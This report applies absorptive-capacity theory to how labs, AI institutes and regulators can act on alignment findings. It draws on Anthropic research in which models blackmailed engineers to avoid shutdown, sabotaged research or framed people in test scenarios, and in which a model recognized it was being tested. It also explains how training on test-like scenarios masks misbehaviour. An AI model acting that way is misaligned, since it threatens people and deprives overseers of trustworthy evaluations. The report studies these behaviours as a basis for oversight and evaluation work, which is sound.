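# Absorptive capacity of governments and AI labs for technical alignment findings

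## Alignment findings, their possible users and the kinds of use

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, and how to check whether they do. Companies, universities and government bodies publish its results as papers and blog posts, sometimes with code. Who can act on a result depends partly on what they already know. Organization theorists use the term "absorptive capacity" for an organization's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, understand it and apply it.

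### What an alignment finding is

The word "alignment" covers both a property and an activity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, where the intentions may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the work of creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, with most of the current emphasis on behaviour. So an alignment finding may be a method for changing how a model behaves, or a result about how well a test detects bad behaviour.

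Developers build a general-purpose model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from a very large body of text and other data. In post-training, developers refine the resulting base model. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalizes those they do not. They also run evaluations, which systematically assess, before or after release, what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

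A finding from Anthropic, the company that trains the Claude models, shows how detailed alignment findings can be. In earlier tests, the company had placed models from across the industry in fictional ethical dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first generated scenarios much like the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the sample answers also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with a larger set of such answers, totalling about 85 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

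The researchers then tried conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of these had as much effect as the 85 million, and the resulting model also scored better on a broader alignment assessment. By contrast, training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models in situations far from its training.

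A developer can learn from this which training data to write. Anyone who tests models can learn that a near-perfect score may reflect training on the test, in which case it is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

### Who could act on a finding

A frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, acts on a finding by changing a step in its training. Anthropic has done this with its own results. A rival lab would have to work from the published account, and the details of the method matter a good deal. In the last step of producing the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. An engineer who took the general idea from the summary and missed the rewriting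 would have gained very little. Published code makes a method somewhat easier to reproduce. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) released code with their paper, *Model Spec Midtraining*, which describes a related method in which the developer trains a model on synthetic documents about its intended behaviour after pre-training and before the usual alignment training. A lab trying it would still need its own written specification and people able to tell whether the method had worked on a different model.

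A government AI institute is a state body that tests and studies advanced AI, usually without power to make or enforce rules. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, set out to run evaluations, do foundational safety research and exchange information. According to *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), the United States, Japan and Canada then announced similar initiatives. An institute acts on a finding mostly by adding or changing a test. After reading about the blackmail scenarios, its staff might write new ones that look nothing like the published set, because a developer could have trained a model on anything similar. They would need the skill to build such tests and enough access to the model to run them.

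A regulator has legal power to demand information, enforce rules or impose penalties. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (quoted in Reuel and colleagues). BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report of the same name, gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission's enforcement powers begin. A regulator can act on a finding by writing it into a rule or guidance, or by questioning a company, for example about whether it trained a model on scenarios resembling the evaluations it reported. Someone on the regulator's staff has to know that the question is worth asking and be able to judge the answer. This is harder because what counts as "state of the art" changes whenever a result like Anthropic's comes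 out.

Ministers and legislators pass laws, set up and fund the bodies that test AI models, and decide how long to wait for better evidence, but they do not train or test models themselves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in deciding how long to wait, because early action may entrench measures that do not work and delay may leave society exposed. A minister can face that choice without understanding fine-tuning if an adviser understands it. The Harvard scholar Carol Weiss observed in *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to American evaluators, that policymakers rely on their staff to keep them informed, and that the staff can turn to research offices inside government.

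The knowledge may also be held outside the organization. Reuel and colleagues point out that regulators often hand part of their work to standard-setting bodies and private auditors. They regard this as a partial remedy at best, because qualified auditors are also scarce and most experts on standards committees come from the regulated industry.

### Direct, conceptual and symbolic use

Weiss's 1979 article *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* sets out seven models of how officials use research, according to AcaWiki's summary. They range from research that solves a defined problem to research that agencies commission to deflect criticism. According to *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making*, later scholars, including Pelz and Beyer, reworked her scheme, and three kinds of use now dominate the literature.

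Direct use, which the literature calls instrumental, is a change in a decision, rule, test or training practice because of a particular finding. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) defines it as knowledge leading people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. *How are mathematical models and results from mathematical models of vaccine-preventable diseases*, a study of global health organizations, also requires that one can trace the decision to a specific piece of research. A lab would be making direct use of the Anthropic paper if the paper led it to replace its test-like training scenarios with advice conversations.

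Conceptual use means that a finding changes how people think about a problem without settling any one decision. An official who learns that models can distinguish tests from real use, and then trusts clean test reports less, has used the research conceptually even if no rule changes.

In symbolic use, people cite a finding to support a decision they have already made. For example, a legislator who decided long ago to vote for an AI bill might bring up the blackmail experiments in the debate.

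The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) credits Weiss with another scheme, which includes "imposed" use, where a mandate obliges people to apply research. The state-of-the-art clause in the AI Act comes close to this. The Council also warns that the categories blur in practice, and doubts that officials can distinguish them sharply when explaining their own behaviour. Symbolic use is especially hard to establish because policymakers may not admit to it or even be conscious of it, according to *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for assessing the influence of research on policy. These difficulties are a reason to set a fairly strict standard of proof for AI. A footnote in a government document is poor evidence of direct use. Showing direct use requires a named finding, a particular decision, and some reason to think the decision would have been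 different without the finding.

By that standard, direct use is probably the exception in government. Weiss thought in 1979 that single studies sometimes affected decisions, but usually minor and narrow ones. Conaway, a former chief research officer in Massachusetts's education department, cites Weiss's earlier remark that officials turn to research less for solutions than to get their bearings on a problem. Later surveys partly agree. *Looking for interaction* found that conceptual use was the most common kind among Dutch local health officials, and *Type, frequency and purpose of information used to inform public health policy* found the same in public health agencies. Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004), in *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research*, surveyed 833 government officials and found that all three kinds of use played a significant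 role at the same time. None of this work is about AI, so it offers only a rough starting estimate. The Dutch study also has a result that bears on expertise. Both direct and symbolic use increased when officials had taken part in the research themselves.

Labs may differ from ministries in this respect. Weiss doubted direct use partly because social science does not readily turn into technologies that others can replicate, whereas a company with a model to train can replicate a training method.

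### The claim about expertise

A funder may back an alignment project because it expects a lab to adopt the method or an institute to run the test. The project's value then depends on the chance that the research succeeds, the chance that some organization applies the result, and the good that follows if it does. If the chance of application is close to zero, the project is worth little on those grounds, however sound the science. It might still be worth funding for its conceptual use, which usually requires less technical skill from the reader. But a funder who thinks missing expertise is the obstacle could reasonably fund technical fellowships in government, or people who turn findings into usable tests, before funding more research.

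The Singapore Consensus was written with such readers in mind. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues sort their research priorities by policy area to inform funding, and they identify areas where a lack of new results is not the main problem. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. They consider the science of child safety comparatively mature, and say progress there depends mainly on standardization, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

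Reuel and colleagues emphasize expertise, at least for governments. They argue that a government needs technical people to set priorities, turn them into verifiable requirements, and enforce those requirements against companies that know more than it does. As a cautionary example, they cite engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration who did not fully understand the risks of the flight-control software implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes. The software received a low-risk classification and so avoided closer scrutiny. The example is suggestive, but Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that limited resources and industry pressure also contributed to the failure. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well prepared governments are to govern AI.

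This report examines the claim that governments without enough in-house expertise cannot directly use outside alignment research, and extends that claim to AI labs.

"Cannot" is a strong word, and Weiss's account of direct use gives some reason to doubt that expertise is the whole story. She thought it took an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances" for commissioned research to settle a decision, and AcaWiki reproduces her list:

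- a well-defined decision;
- people with the responsibility and jurisdiction to make it;
- an issue that turns at least partly on information;
- a correct idea of which information is needed;
- research that fits the circumstances of the choice;
- clear and well-supported findings;
- findings that arrive while the decision is still open;
- findings that decision-makers understand, and that do not run counter to strong political interests.

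Expertise most clearly helps people know what information to look for and understand it when they get it. It may also help them judge whether a finding is well supported. The remaining conditions depend mostly on legal authority, timing, politics and the state of the research. An institute without the power to demand a lab's training data could not find out whether the lab had trained on the test, however many capable engineers it hired. Weiss's list does not include access to the models themselves, which outside researchers need for much alignment work.

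## The theory of absorptive capacity

The economist Wesley Cohen and the management scholar Daniel Levinthal argued in *Innovation and Learning*, a 1989 article, that a company has to do its own research before it can make much use of anyone else's. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, call this Cohen and Levinthal's critical insight. Economists had traditionally assumed that rivals could use a company's research results for free once they leaked out, which gave every company a reason to spend less on research. If companies need their own research to use outside findings, a large stock of those findings can instead be a reason to do more.

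Development economists used the term "absorptive capacity" before Cohen and Levinthal did, but for a different idea, that the more a country invests, the less productive each new investment becomes, according to Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*. Cohen and Levinthal applied the term to the single firm, and their definition changed slightly between their two main papers, as van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003) show in *Absorptive Capacity*. In 1989 they defined it as the ability to "identify, assimilate and exploit knowledge from the environment". The definition in Cohen and Levinthal (1990), *Absorptive Capacity*, began with recognizing the value of new information and ended with applying it "to commercial ends". Little in their reasoning about learning depends on profit, so a public body's purposes could replace the commercial ones.

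### Prior related knowledge

The 1990 paper starts from the psychology of individual learning. People store new things in memory by linking them to what they already know, so someone who knows more concepts in a field learns the next one more easily. Cohen and Levinthal cite an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was the first language, partly because the Pascal students better understood what the programming concepts meant.

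People learn much less from exposure alone. A person can hear a foreign language all day without learning its words. Similarly, someone who reads a paper's conclusion without the background needed to use it may be able to repeat it but not know where it applies. Effort also matters. Cohen and Levinthal cite the psychologist Harry Harlow, who found that if learners stop practising one type of problem before they have mastered it, little carries over to the next.

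"Absorptive Capacity: A New Perspective on Learning and Innovation" uses "prior related knowledge" to mean anything from basic skills and a common vocabulary to familiarity with the latest results in a field. People need some knowledge very close to the new knowledge in order to understand it, and some that is more distant, because nobody can predict where the next useful idea will come from and a varied background makes it more likely to connect with something familiar. Each thing learned makes the next easier to learn, so expertise accumulates, and it usually shifts only a little at a time.

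They also argue that learning what others have found takes much the same abilities as solving new problems. If so, an organization that wants people to apply research will often be trying to hire the people who could be doing research instead.

### Gatekeepers, shared language and hired expertise

An organization's absorptive capacity depends on more than what its individual employees can absorb, because the person who reads a finding is often not the one who could use it. When most staff know little about an outside field, a few people tend to become gatekeepers, who follow developments there and translate them for their colleagues. When the field is close to the organization's daily work, staff can read the material themselves, and a gatekeeper mainly saves them time.

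Relying on gatekeepers has two weaknesses. First, colleagues need some background of their own to understand even a good translation, and they need more when the subject is more specialized. A single technical adviser may therefore change very little despite understanding everything. Second, gatekeepers work less well when a field is moving quickly and nobody can tell which team will need a given piece of knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal think it is better in those conditions to put a fairly wide range of staff in contact with outside sources.

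Colleagues also need a common language, but a group whose members all have the same training may be unable to make sense of ideas from elsewhere, however easily it communicates internally. In the extreme case it rejects them because they come from outside, which managers call the "not-invented-here" syndrome. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that this may explain why, in Katz and Allen's 1982 study of 50 research and development groups, members communicated less with outsiders the longer their group had worked together. They recommend that colleagues' knowledge overlap only in part, and give the example of Japanese companies that moved research staff into marketing or manufacturing, often for several years. It also helps if people know who else understands a subject, inside or outside the organization.

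An organization that lacks expertise can hire specialists, pay consultants or take over another company. Cohen and Levinthal think this works only up to a point when the new knowledge has to fit in with everything else the organization does. A newcomer may know the science but not the organization's procedures, particular needs or outside contacts, and much of that is unwritten and comes only with experience. They cite Lee and Allen, who found long delays before new technical staff were fully integrated, especially in product and process development.

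Newly recruited managers can still bring in outside techniques, as they did at a medium-sized British company that had to respond to radical changes in its market. They acted as gatekeepers, according to a long-running study by Jones described in *Absorptive Capacity* (Easterby-Smith, Graça and colleagues, 2008). So hiring is probably limited more by how long it takes and how much the existing staff can follow than by whether it can work at all.

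### Lock-out

Because expertise accumulates, an early decision not to invest in it can be hard to reverse. In an extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout", a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again be able to use new knowledge from it, however valuable that knowledge becomes.

Two mechanisms contribute to this. First, a firm needs some expertise to recognize from intermediate advances how important a field will become. Without it, the firm goes on thinking the field is unimportant, does not invest, and so misses the significance of the next advance too. Second, a firm that skipped the early learning has to pay more to reach a given level later, so catching up may not be worthwhile even after its managers realize their mistake. This can happen even if the managers make reasonable choices given what they know at each step, because what they know depends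 on earlier choices.

Expertise also affects ambition. People with more expertise notice more technical opportunities and set their goals by what has become possible. Those with less tend to look for new methods only after poor results on an ordinary measure such as profit or market share. Cohen and Levinthal expect both patterns to be fairly stable, since an organization that does little innovative work also notices little that would prompt it to do more.

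It is unclear how common lock-out is. Cohen and Levinthal supported the idea in 1990 with reasoning and a few examples, such as the manufacturers that left the calculator industry when electronic devices replaced electromechanical ones. Their statistical analysis covered a single period, so it could not track firms that fell behind. Aghion and Jaravel discuss the same question for whole economies. A country far behind the technological frontier gains more each time it adopts a leading technology, which helps it catch up. But adopting the technology takes skilled people, who tend to move to places that already have many of them. In a study of American states by Aghion and colleagues, spending on research education raised growth more in states nearer the frontier, and migration of skilled workers into the more advanced states accounted for nearly 40% of the total effect.

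Aghion and Jaravel add that when absorptive capacity is low enough, further growth in outside knowledge may not increase the incentive to build that capacity. A large increase in new research would then leave the least prepared organizations no better able to use it.

### The 1989 model

Cohen and Levinthal's earlier article put the core of this reasoning into an equation. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

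z = M + g(θS + T)

Here z is the amount a company adds to its technical knowledge. M is its own research, S is the research of other companies in its industry, and θ is the share of S that spills over, meaning that others could use it. T is knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities and government laboratories. The expression in brackets is the outside knowledge within the company's reach, and g, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of it that the company can absorb.

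In the model, g rises with M, because doing research teaches people to understand research, and falls as outside knowledge gets harder to learn. Cohen and Levinthal also assume that a company's own research raises g more when the outside knowledge is harder to learn. If anyone could use a result without special training, a company's own research would not improve its ability to absorb that result.

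Knowledge can be hard in this sense because it is complex, because nobody has fully written it down, or because it builds on many earlier results that the reader also has to know. It can also be hard because it was produced for purposes other than the company's needs, as university research usually is. A fast-moving field such as AI is harder because keeping up with it takes more people.

As an invented example, suppose S is 20, θ is 0.5 and T is 10. The pool is then 0.5 × 20 + 10 = 20. The table compares a company that does little research (M = 2) with one that does four times as much (M = 8).

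| Outside knowledge | Own research (M) | Fraction absorbed (g) | Amount absorbed (g × 20) | Total (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Hard | 8 | 0.6 | 12 | 20 |
| Easy | 2 | 0.7 | 14 | 16 |
| Easy | 8 | 0.9 | 18 | 26 |

In both cases, the six extra units of research directly add six units of knowledge. When the outside knowledge is easy to learn, they also let the company absorb four more units from the pool, so z rises by 10. When it is hard to learn, they let the company absorb ten more, so z rises by 16. The company's own research is worth more when learning is difficult, and most of its value then comes from helping the company learn from others.

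If the pool, θS + T, stays the same size, one more unit of a company's own research is worth 1 + g′(θS + T), where g′ is the amount by which that unit raises g. The 1 is the direct result of the research, and the rest is the additional learning from the pool. Since g′ multiplies the whole pool, a larger pool gives a company more reason to do research.

In the same example, if new research from outside the industry doubles T to 20, the pool grows to 30. With hard knowledge, the company that does little research sees its knowledge rise from 4 to 5, while the other's rises from 20 to 26, so the prepared company gains six times as much. A funder that wanted to help the unprepared company might do better to raise its M or make the knowledge easier to absorb. With easy knowledge, even the company with M = 2 would gain seven of the ten new units. Cohen and Levinthal similarly expect technological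 innovations in general to spread faster when they come built into equipment than when users have to supply complementary expertise.

The numbers for g are assumptions, and so is the rule that an organization's own research always matters more when knowledge is harder to absorb. Leahy and Neary accept this rule when the knowledge is fairly easy, but they argue that it fails as absorption becomes nearly impossible, because no realistic amount of research would then help. In one version of the model they examine, with two identical firms, the learning bonus from own research is proportional to d(1 − d), where d is difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bonus is zero at both ends and largest in the middle. If they are right, a modest investment in staff will help most with findings that are demanding but still possible to absorb, and may hardly help with the very hardest ones.

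They also object that g in the original model does not depend on how much outside research there is. A company with a staff of ten would absorb the same fraction of a vast literature as of a small one, which seems unlikely when people have limited time to read.

### The test on American business units

Cohen and Levinthal could not observe g, so they tested the model indirectly. If companies do research partly to learn, they should spend more on it where more useful outside knowledge is available, and this effect should be stronger where the knowledge is harder to absorb.

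Their data covered 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms, in 151 lines of business. The outcome was research and development spending as a percentage of sales between 1975 and 1977, which they took from data collected by the Federal Trade Commission. To measure how much useful knowledge was available, they used a survey in which managers of research laboratories rated, on a seven-point scale, the relevance of eleven fields of science to technical progress in their line of business. The managers also rated the importance of outside sources such as universities and suppliers.

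They had no direct measure of difficulty, so they assumed that companies find knowledge from basic sciences, such as chemistry and physics, harder to use than knowledge from applied sciences, such as metallurgy and materials science, because basic knowledge is less suited to a company's immediate needs. A high rating for a basic science should therefore go with more research spending than the same rating for an applied one.

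When they estimated one common effect for all the basic sciences and another for all the applied ones, an extra point on the scale was associated with an increase in spending of about 0.19% of sales for a basic science and a decrease of 0.08% of sales for an applied science. The difference was statistically significant at the 1% level in all three of their estimation methods. Computer science was an exception among the applied sciences, with an effect similar to that of some basic sciences. They suggested that its rapid progress had made it hard to keep up with, which is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

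The effects of the outside sources also followed the predicted order. Universities, whose knowledge is the least suited to a company's needs, had the largest effect, followed by government laboratories, suppliers of materials and suppliers of equipment, though not every step in that ranking was statistically significant. Leaks of knowledge to competitors discouraged research less in industries that relied more on basic science. In chemicals and electrical equipment, companies seemed to do more research where more knowledge leaked out, but this result was not quite significant with one method and was not a direct test of the model.

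This is decent evidence that companies spend on research as if it helped them learn, but the study didn't directly observe whether companies understood outside findings. The survey ratings were averages for whole industries, so they provide little evidence about why one company learns more than another in the same industry. Industries close to basic science may also spend more for other reasons, such as more expensive experiments.

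Later studies support the general idea in other settings. Leahy and Neary list several, including Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen's study of industries in thirteen OECD countries and Cockburn and Henderson's case study of drug companies. Most of this work is about firms with research departments.

### Four stages, and potential against realized capacity

The equation treats absorption as one step that ends with knowledge, but a company with a z of 20 might still do nothing with that knowledge. *Absorptive capacity* (Zahra and George, 2002) divides the process into four stages: acquisition, assimilation, transformation and exploitation. For example, a hospital acquires a trial of a new way to prevent infections when someone there obtains the study, and assimilates it when staff understand why the method works and for which patients. It transforms the knowledge when staff rewrite ward procedures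 to include the method, and exploits it when nurses and doctors follow the new procedures.

Zahra and George group the first two stages as potential absorptive capacity and the last two as realized capacity. A hospital whose doctors read every trial but whose procedures never change has high potential capacity but little realized capacity, so more reading would not help it much. According to Easterby-Smith and colleagues, Zahra and George also asked what moves knowledge from one stage to the next, and pointed to triggers, such as an internal crisis or a change in the market, and to arrangements that bring employees into contact with each other.

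Easterby-Smith and colleagues watched this happen at a British internet company of about 200 people. It had bought ten struggling competitors in three years, mostly for their equipment and customers. The fifth, which they call Wizard, had a better way of looking after existing customers, whereas the parent company relied on cold calls to find new ones. The training manager wanted to adopt Wizard's approach and the sales manager did not, though both understood it well. The training manager won the support of senior management, brought in key people from Wizard, and merged the direct sales staff and the customer service department into one sales force. The sales manager left. Within about a year, senior managers had begun to doubt the project teams that the training manager had set up to integrate each purchase, and the training manager had also left.

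The researchers conclude that appreciating the outside knowledge depended on what people knew and on their interests, while applying it depended on old arguments and internal politics. They studied only three organizations, so they cannot establish how often this happens, but their case shows that the last two stages can fail for reasons unrelated to understanding.

In 2007, Todorova and Durisin objected to parts of the four-stage scheme. They wanted to restore the step of recognizing a finding's value, which Cohen and Levinthal had put first and the newer scheme had left out (Lewin, Massini and Peeters, 2008, *The Configuration of Internal and External Practiced Routines of Absorptive Capacity*). An organization can have a paper in its library for years without anyone seeing that it matters. Todorova and Durisin also gave more attention to power relationships and added feedback, since using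 knowledge changes what an organization can absorb later.

Their other main objection concerned the order of the stages. They saw transformation as an alternative to assimilation. People can assimilate a new idea directly if it fits what they already believe, but otherwise they have to change their way of thinking before they can understand it. This blurs the line between potential and realized capacity, because people have to do some of the adapting before they fully understand the idea. The four stages are still useful for asking where a finding got stuck, as long as nobody treats them as a fixed sequence and recognition counts as part of the first stage.

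### Relative absorptive capacity

Lane and Lubatkin argued in 1998 that an organization's absorptive capacity depends on whom it is learning from. In their account, which Volberda, Foss and Lyles (2009) summarize in *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, a "student" firm's ability to learn from a "teacher" firm depends on how alike the two are. They called this relative absorptive capacity and studied it in research alliances between pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. Firms reported learning more from partners with similar basic scientific knowledge, and similar organizational practices also mattered.

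If an organization's capacity to learn depends on whom it is learning from, a single score for the organization can mislead. A drug company may learn readily from one laboratory and hardly at all from another, with the same staff and budget. Shared scientific knowledge helps its people understand a partner's findings. Similar practices probably help them use those findings, because a method that works in one organization is easier to copy in another that works in much the same way.

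However, a very similar partner has less to teach. Rosenkopf and Almeida, cited by Volberda and colleagues, suggest that connections between firms in dissimilar settings may bring more novel knowledge. The size of similarity's effect on learning is also in doubt. *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning* (Schildt, Keil and Maula, 2012) followed alliances over time and counted how often partners' patents cited each other. Technological similarity increased learning only modestly. Learning rose and then fell over the life of an alliance, so a study of a single moment could easily mislead. Patent citations also miss a good deal, including anything a firm learned but never patented.

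### Measurement and the danger of circularity

By the early 2000s, management researchers used the term widely but often superficially. In *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity*, Lane, Koka and Pathak (2006) analysed 289 papers from 14 journals. Easterby-Smith and colleagues report that only 64 of them discussed the concept fully and four seriously tried to extend it. Most cited the 1990 article in passing. "Reification" means treating an abstraction as a thing, and Lane and colleagues thought researchers had done this by taking absorptive capacity for granted and no longer examining what it consisted of.

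They also criticized how researchers measured it. Cohen and Levinthal had written about language, gatekeepers and the organization of work, but their data were on research and development, and most later studies used similar data. Lewin and colleagues found that these studies relied on research spending, patents or co-authored papers, and did not examine what went on inside the organization. Surveys and case studies did not solve the problem either, because they mostly relied on what organizations reported about themselves.

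Research spending is a poor proxy for expertise in a particular field. A company may spend heavily on laboratories and have nobody who can understand a given paper, and many public bodies have no research budget to measure. Spending can mislead even in the industries where it seems the most natural measure. *R&D/Returns Causality* raises a puzzle about the standard statistical result that companies doing more research seem to profit more from their rivals' research. A firm that does half of an industry's research would seem to have little to learn from firms that each do 5%. One possible explanation is that some firms are innately better at research, so they both spend more on it and earn more from it.

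Circular reasoning is a more basic danger. Suppose an agency ignores a published method for testing the safety of some product. An observer infers from this that the agency lacked absorptive capacity, then cites that lack as the reason it ignored the method. The explanation only restates what happened, and nothing the agency did could have proved it wrong. It may also hide the real cause. If the agency had ten specialists who understood the method perfectly but no legal power to require it, the outcome would have looked the same from outside.

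Volberda and colleagues note that most authors explain absorptive capacity by prior knowledge, and prior knowledge by earlier absorptive capacity. This reasoning is logical when the events happen at different times, as when a student learns algebra and then calculus. But an organization's expertise today may result from its past use of outside research, so someone who measures both at once cannot tell which came first.

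Management scholars have disagreed about whether to measure capabilities directly. Priem and Butler argued in 2001 that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to test a theory that explains differences in performance by unobservable capabilities. Barney replied that direct measurement is unnecessary if the theory specifies where the capabilities come from and what they lead to. Barney's condition is reasonable, but it does not help much when the only evidence of the capability is the outcome it is supposed to explain. Lewin and colleagues suggest looking at routines, the regular practices by which an organization finds outside knowledge, passes it on and decides what to do with it. An outsider can check whether such practices exist without knowing whether any particular finding was used.

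An independent measure would record what an organization's staff know before a finding comes out, and would not count their use of that finding as evidence. Staff backgrounds and publications in the field are a start. A better test might be to give staff a new paper and see whether they can reproduce a result or spot a flaw in the method. The measure should also be specific to the subject, since a staff of chemists may know nothing about software. Wakelin's 1998 study of exporting firms, which Leahy and Neary consider perhaps the most persuasive evidence, partly meets this standard. Wakelin used one set of data to divide the firms into innovators and non-innovators, and a different set to measure research by others. The innovators' exports responded more to that research. Using separate data avoids circular reasoning, but past innovation is only a rough sign of what a firm's staff know.

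The scope of the term also matters. Some of the definitions that Volberda and colleagues review, including Minbaeva's, cover employees' motivation as well as their skills. That may be sensible for a manager who wants to improve results and does not care which of the two was missing. It is a bad choice for anyone comparing explanations, because weak incentives would then count as low absorptive capacity and could not be a rival explanation. The same would happen with legal authority or access to information if realized capacity included them. To test whether expertise limits the use of research, one has to define absorptive capacity narrowly, as knowledge and skill, and then compare organizations that have similar powers, access and incentives but different levels of expertise.

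## What it takes to apply an alignment finding, stage by stage

The knowledge and skills that make up an organization's absorptive capacity depend on the finding it wants to apply. Kutasov and colleagues posted *Teaching Claude Why* on a public blog on 8 May 2026, with an appendix of sample prompts. Anyone with an internet connection can obtain it, but using it takes much more than access.

### The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why*

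Anthropic's researchers investigated why Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that a gap in the safety training was the more likely cause. Most of that training was ordinary chat in which the model didn't use tools, such as an email account. They think that in situations outside the safety training, the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, which includes a lot of science fiction about rogue AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

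To measure the effect of new training, the researchers used honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. The main figure is the average rate of misbehaviour across three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers also ran a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models. Anthropic finished pre-training both models before it published the blackmail scenarios, so their pre-training data could not have included descriptions of the test.

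These were the honeypot results for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Extra training data | Tokens | Average misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, answers without misbehaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, answers that also give ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

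Both methods reached about 1% on the honeypots, but on the broader assessment the model trained on advice conversations did better than those trained on either the small or the large set of test-like scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like scenarios risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it rarer on audits that play no part in the training.

Another method carried over to new situations. The researchers had Claude write documents discussing its constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then trained a base model on them. A large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. These rates are for blackmail alone in an experimental model, so they are not comparable with those in the table. The model learned less about the constitution when the researchers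 turned the same content into questions and answers. In a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through further reinforcement learning.

Anthropic got these results on its own models and mostly its own tests, and the researchers say they do not fully understand why some of the methods work. The experiments are better evidence than the comparison between released models, because Anthropic changed many other parts of its training between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had realized when it was in a test, which may also help explain its very low score.

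### Acquisition

Three hypothetical organizations could use this paper. The first, the "specialist lab", has its own alignment team. The second, the "engineering lab", has excellent engineers but few people who study alignment. The third is a regulator reading a developer's safety report, which gives a blackmail rate of 0%.

All three can download the paper, so the hard part at this stage is recognizing that it applies to them. Staff at the specialist lab need to know what their own safety training contains. If that training is also mostly chat, their model may have the same gap, even if it has never blackmailed anyone in a test. A team that dismissed the paper as a fix for a quirk of Claude might discover the mistake months later, when its model behaved well in conversation but badly when working alone with tools.

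The engineering lab would probably hear about the paper second-hand, for example through *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, a digest on the forum LessWrong that repeated the paper's caution about training on test-like scenarios. Engineers who read the digest would get the main warning with almost no effort. But someone has to follow such digests and notice that the lab has no held-out audits of its own. Otherwise the lab will carry on as before, and its test scores won't reveal a problem.

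Recognition is probably hardest for the regulator, because nothing in a report of 0% shows that Anthropic's paper is relevant. Someone on the staff must already know that a good score can come from training on the test. Otherwise the regulator will find the report reassuring, and the mistake will go unnoticed unless another tester gets a very different result or the model causes harm.

### Assimilation

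Understanding the paper mostly means understanding its comparisons. The sample answers that lowered the rate only to 15% already showed good behaviour, so the further fall to 3% came from the reasons given in the better answers. A specialist would notice this and would also look at the ablations, experiments that leave out one step to see how much it contributes. The rate was 2%, within the margin of error, when the researchers left out the step in which Claude improved the users' questions, but 19% when they left out the rewritten answers. A team that misread this and focused on improving the questions would discover its mistake fairly soon, because its model would hardly improve.

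The engineering lab could make a mistake that is much harder to notice. Its engineers see two methods that both reach about 1%. They can produce 85 million tokens of data without much difficulty, and they choose the test-like scenarios because those look most relevant. The model then gets an excellent honeypot score, and only an audit with quite different scenarios would show that it had changed little elsewhere. The engineers lack knowledge about generalization, meaning whether behaviour that a model learns in one setting carries over to others.

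The regulator also needs to understand generalization, but not the details of fine-tuning. Its staff should know that a score of 0% may mean that the model behaves well, that the developer trained it on similar cases, or that the model recognized the test. If they consider only the first explanation, they will rate this developer above a rival that reports 3%, even though the rival's model may be safer and could do better on a new test.

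### Transformation

To adapt the method, the specialist lab needs a written description of how its model should behave, which it can use to check and rewrite answers. It could start from Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which anyone may use without permission. But Anthropic wrote that document for its own general-access models, and another company may want different behaviour.

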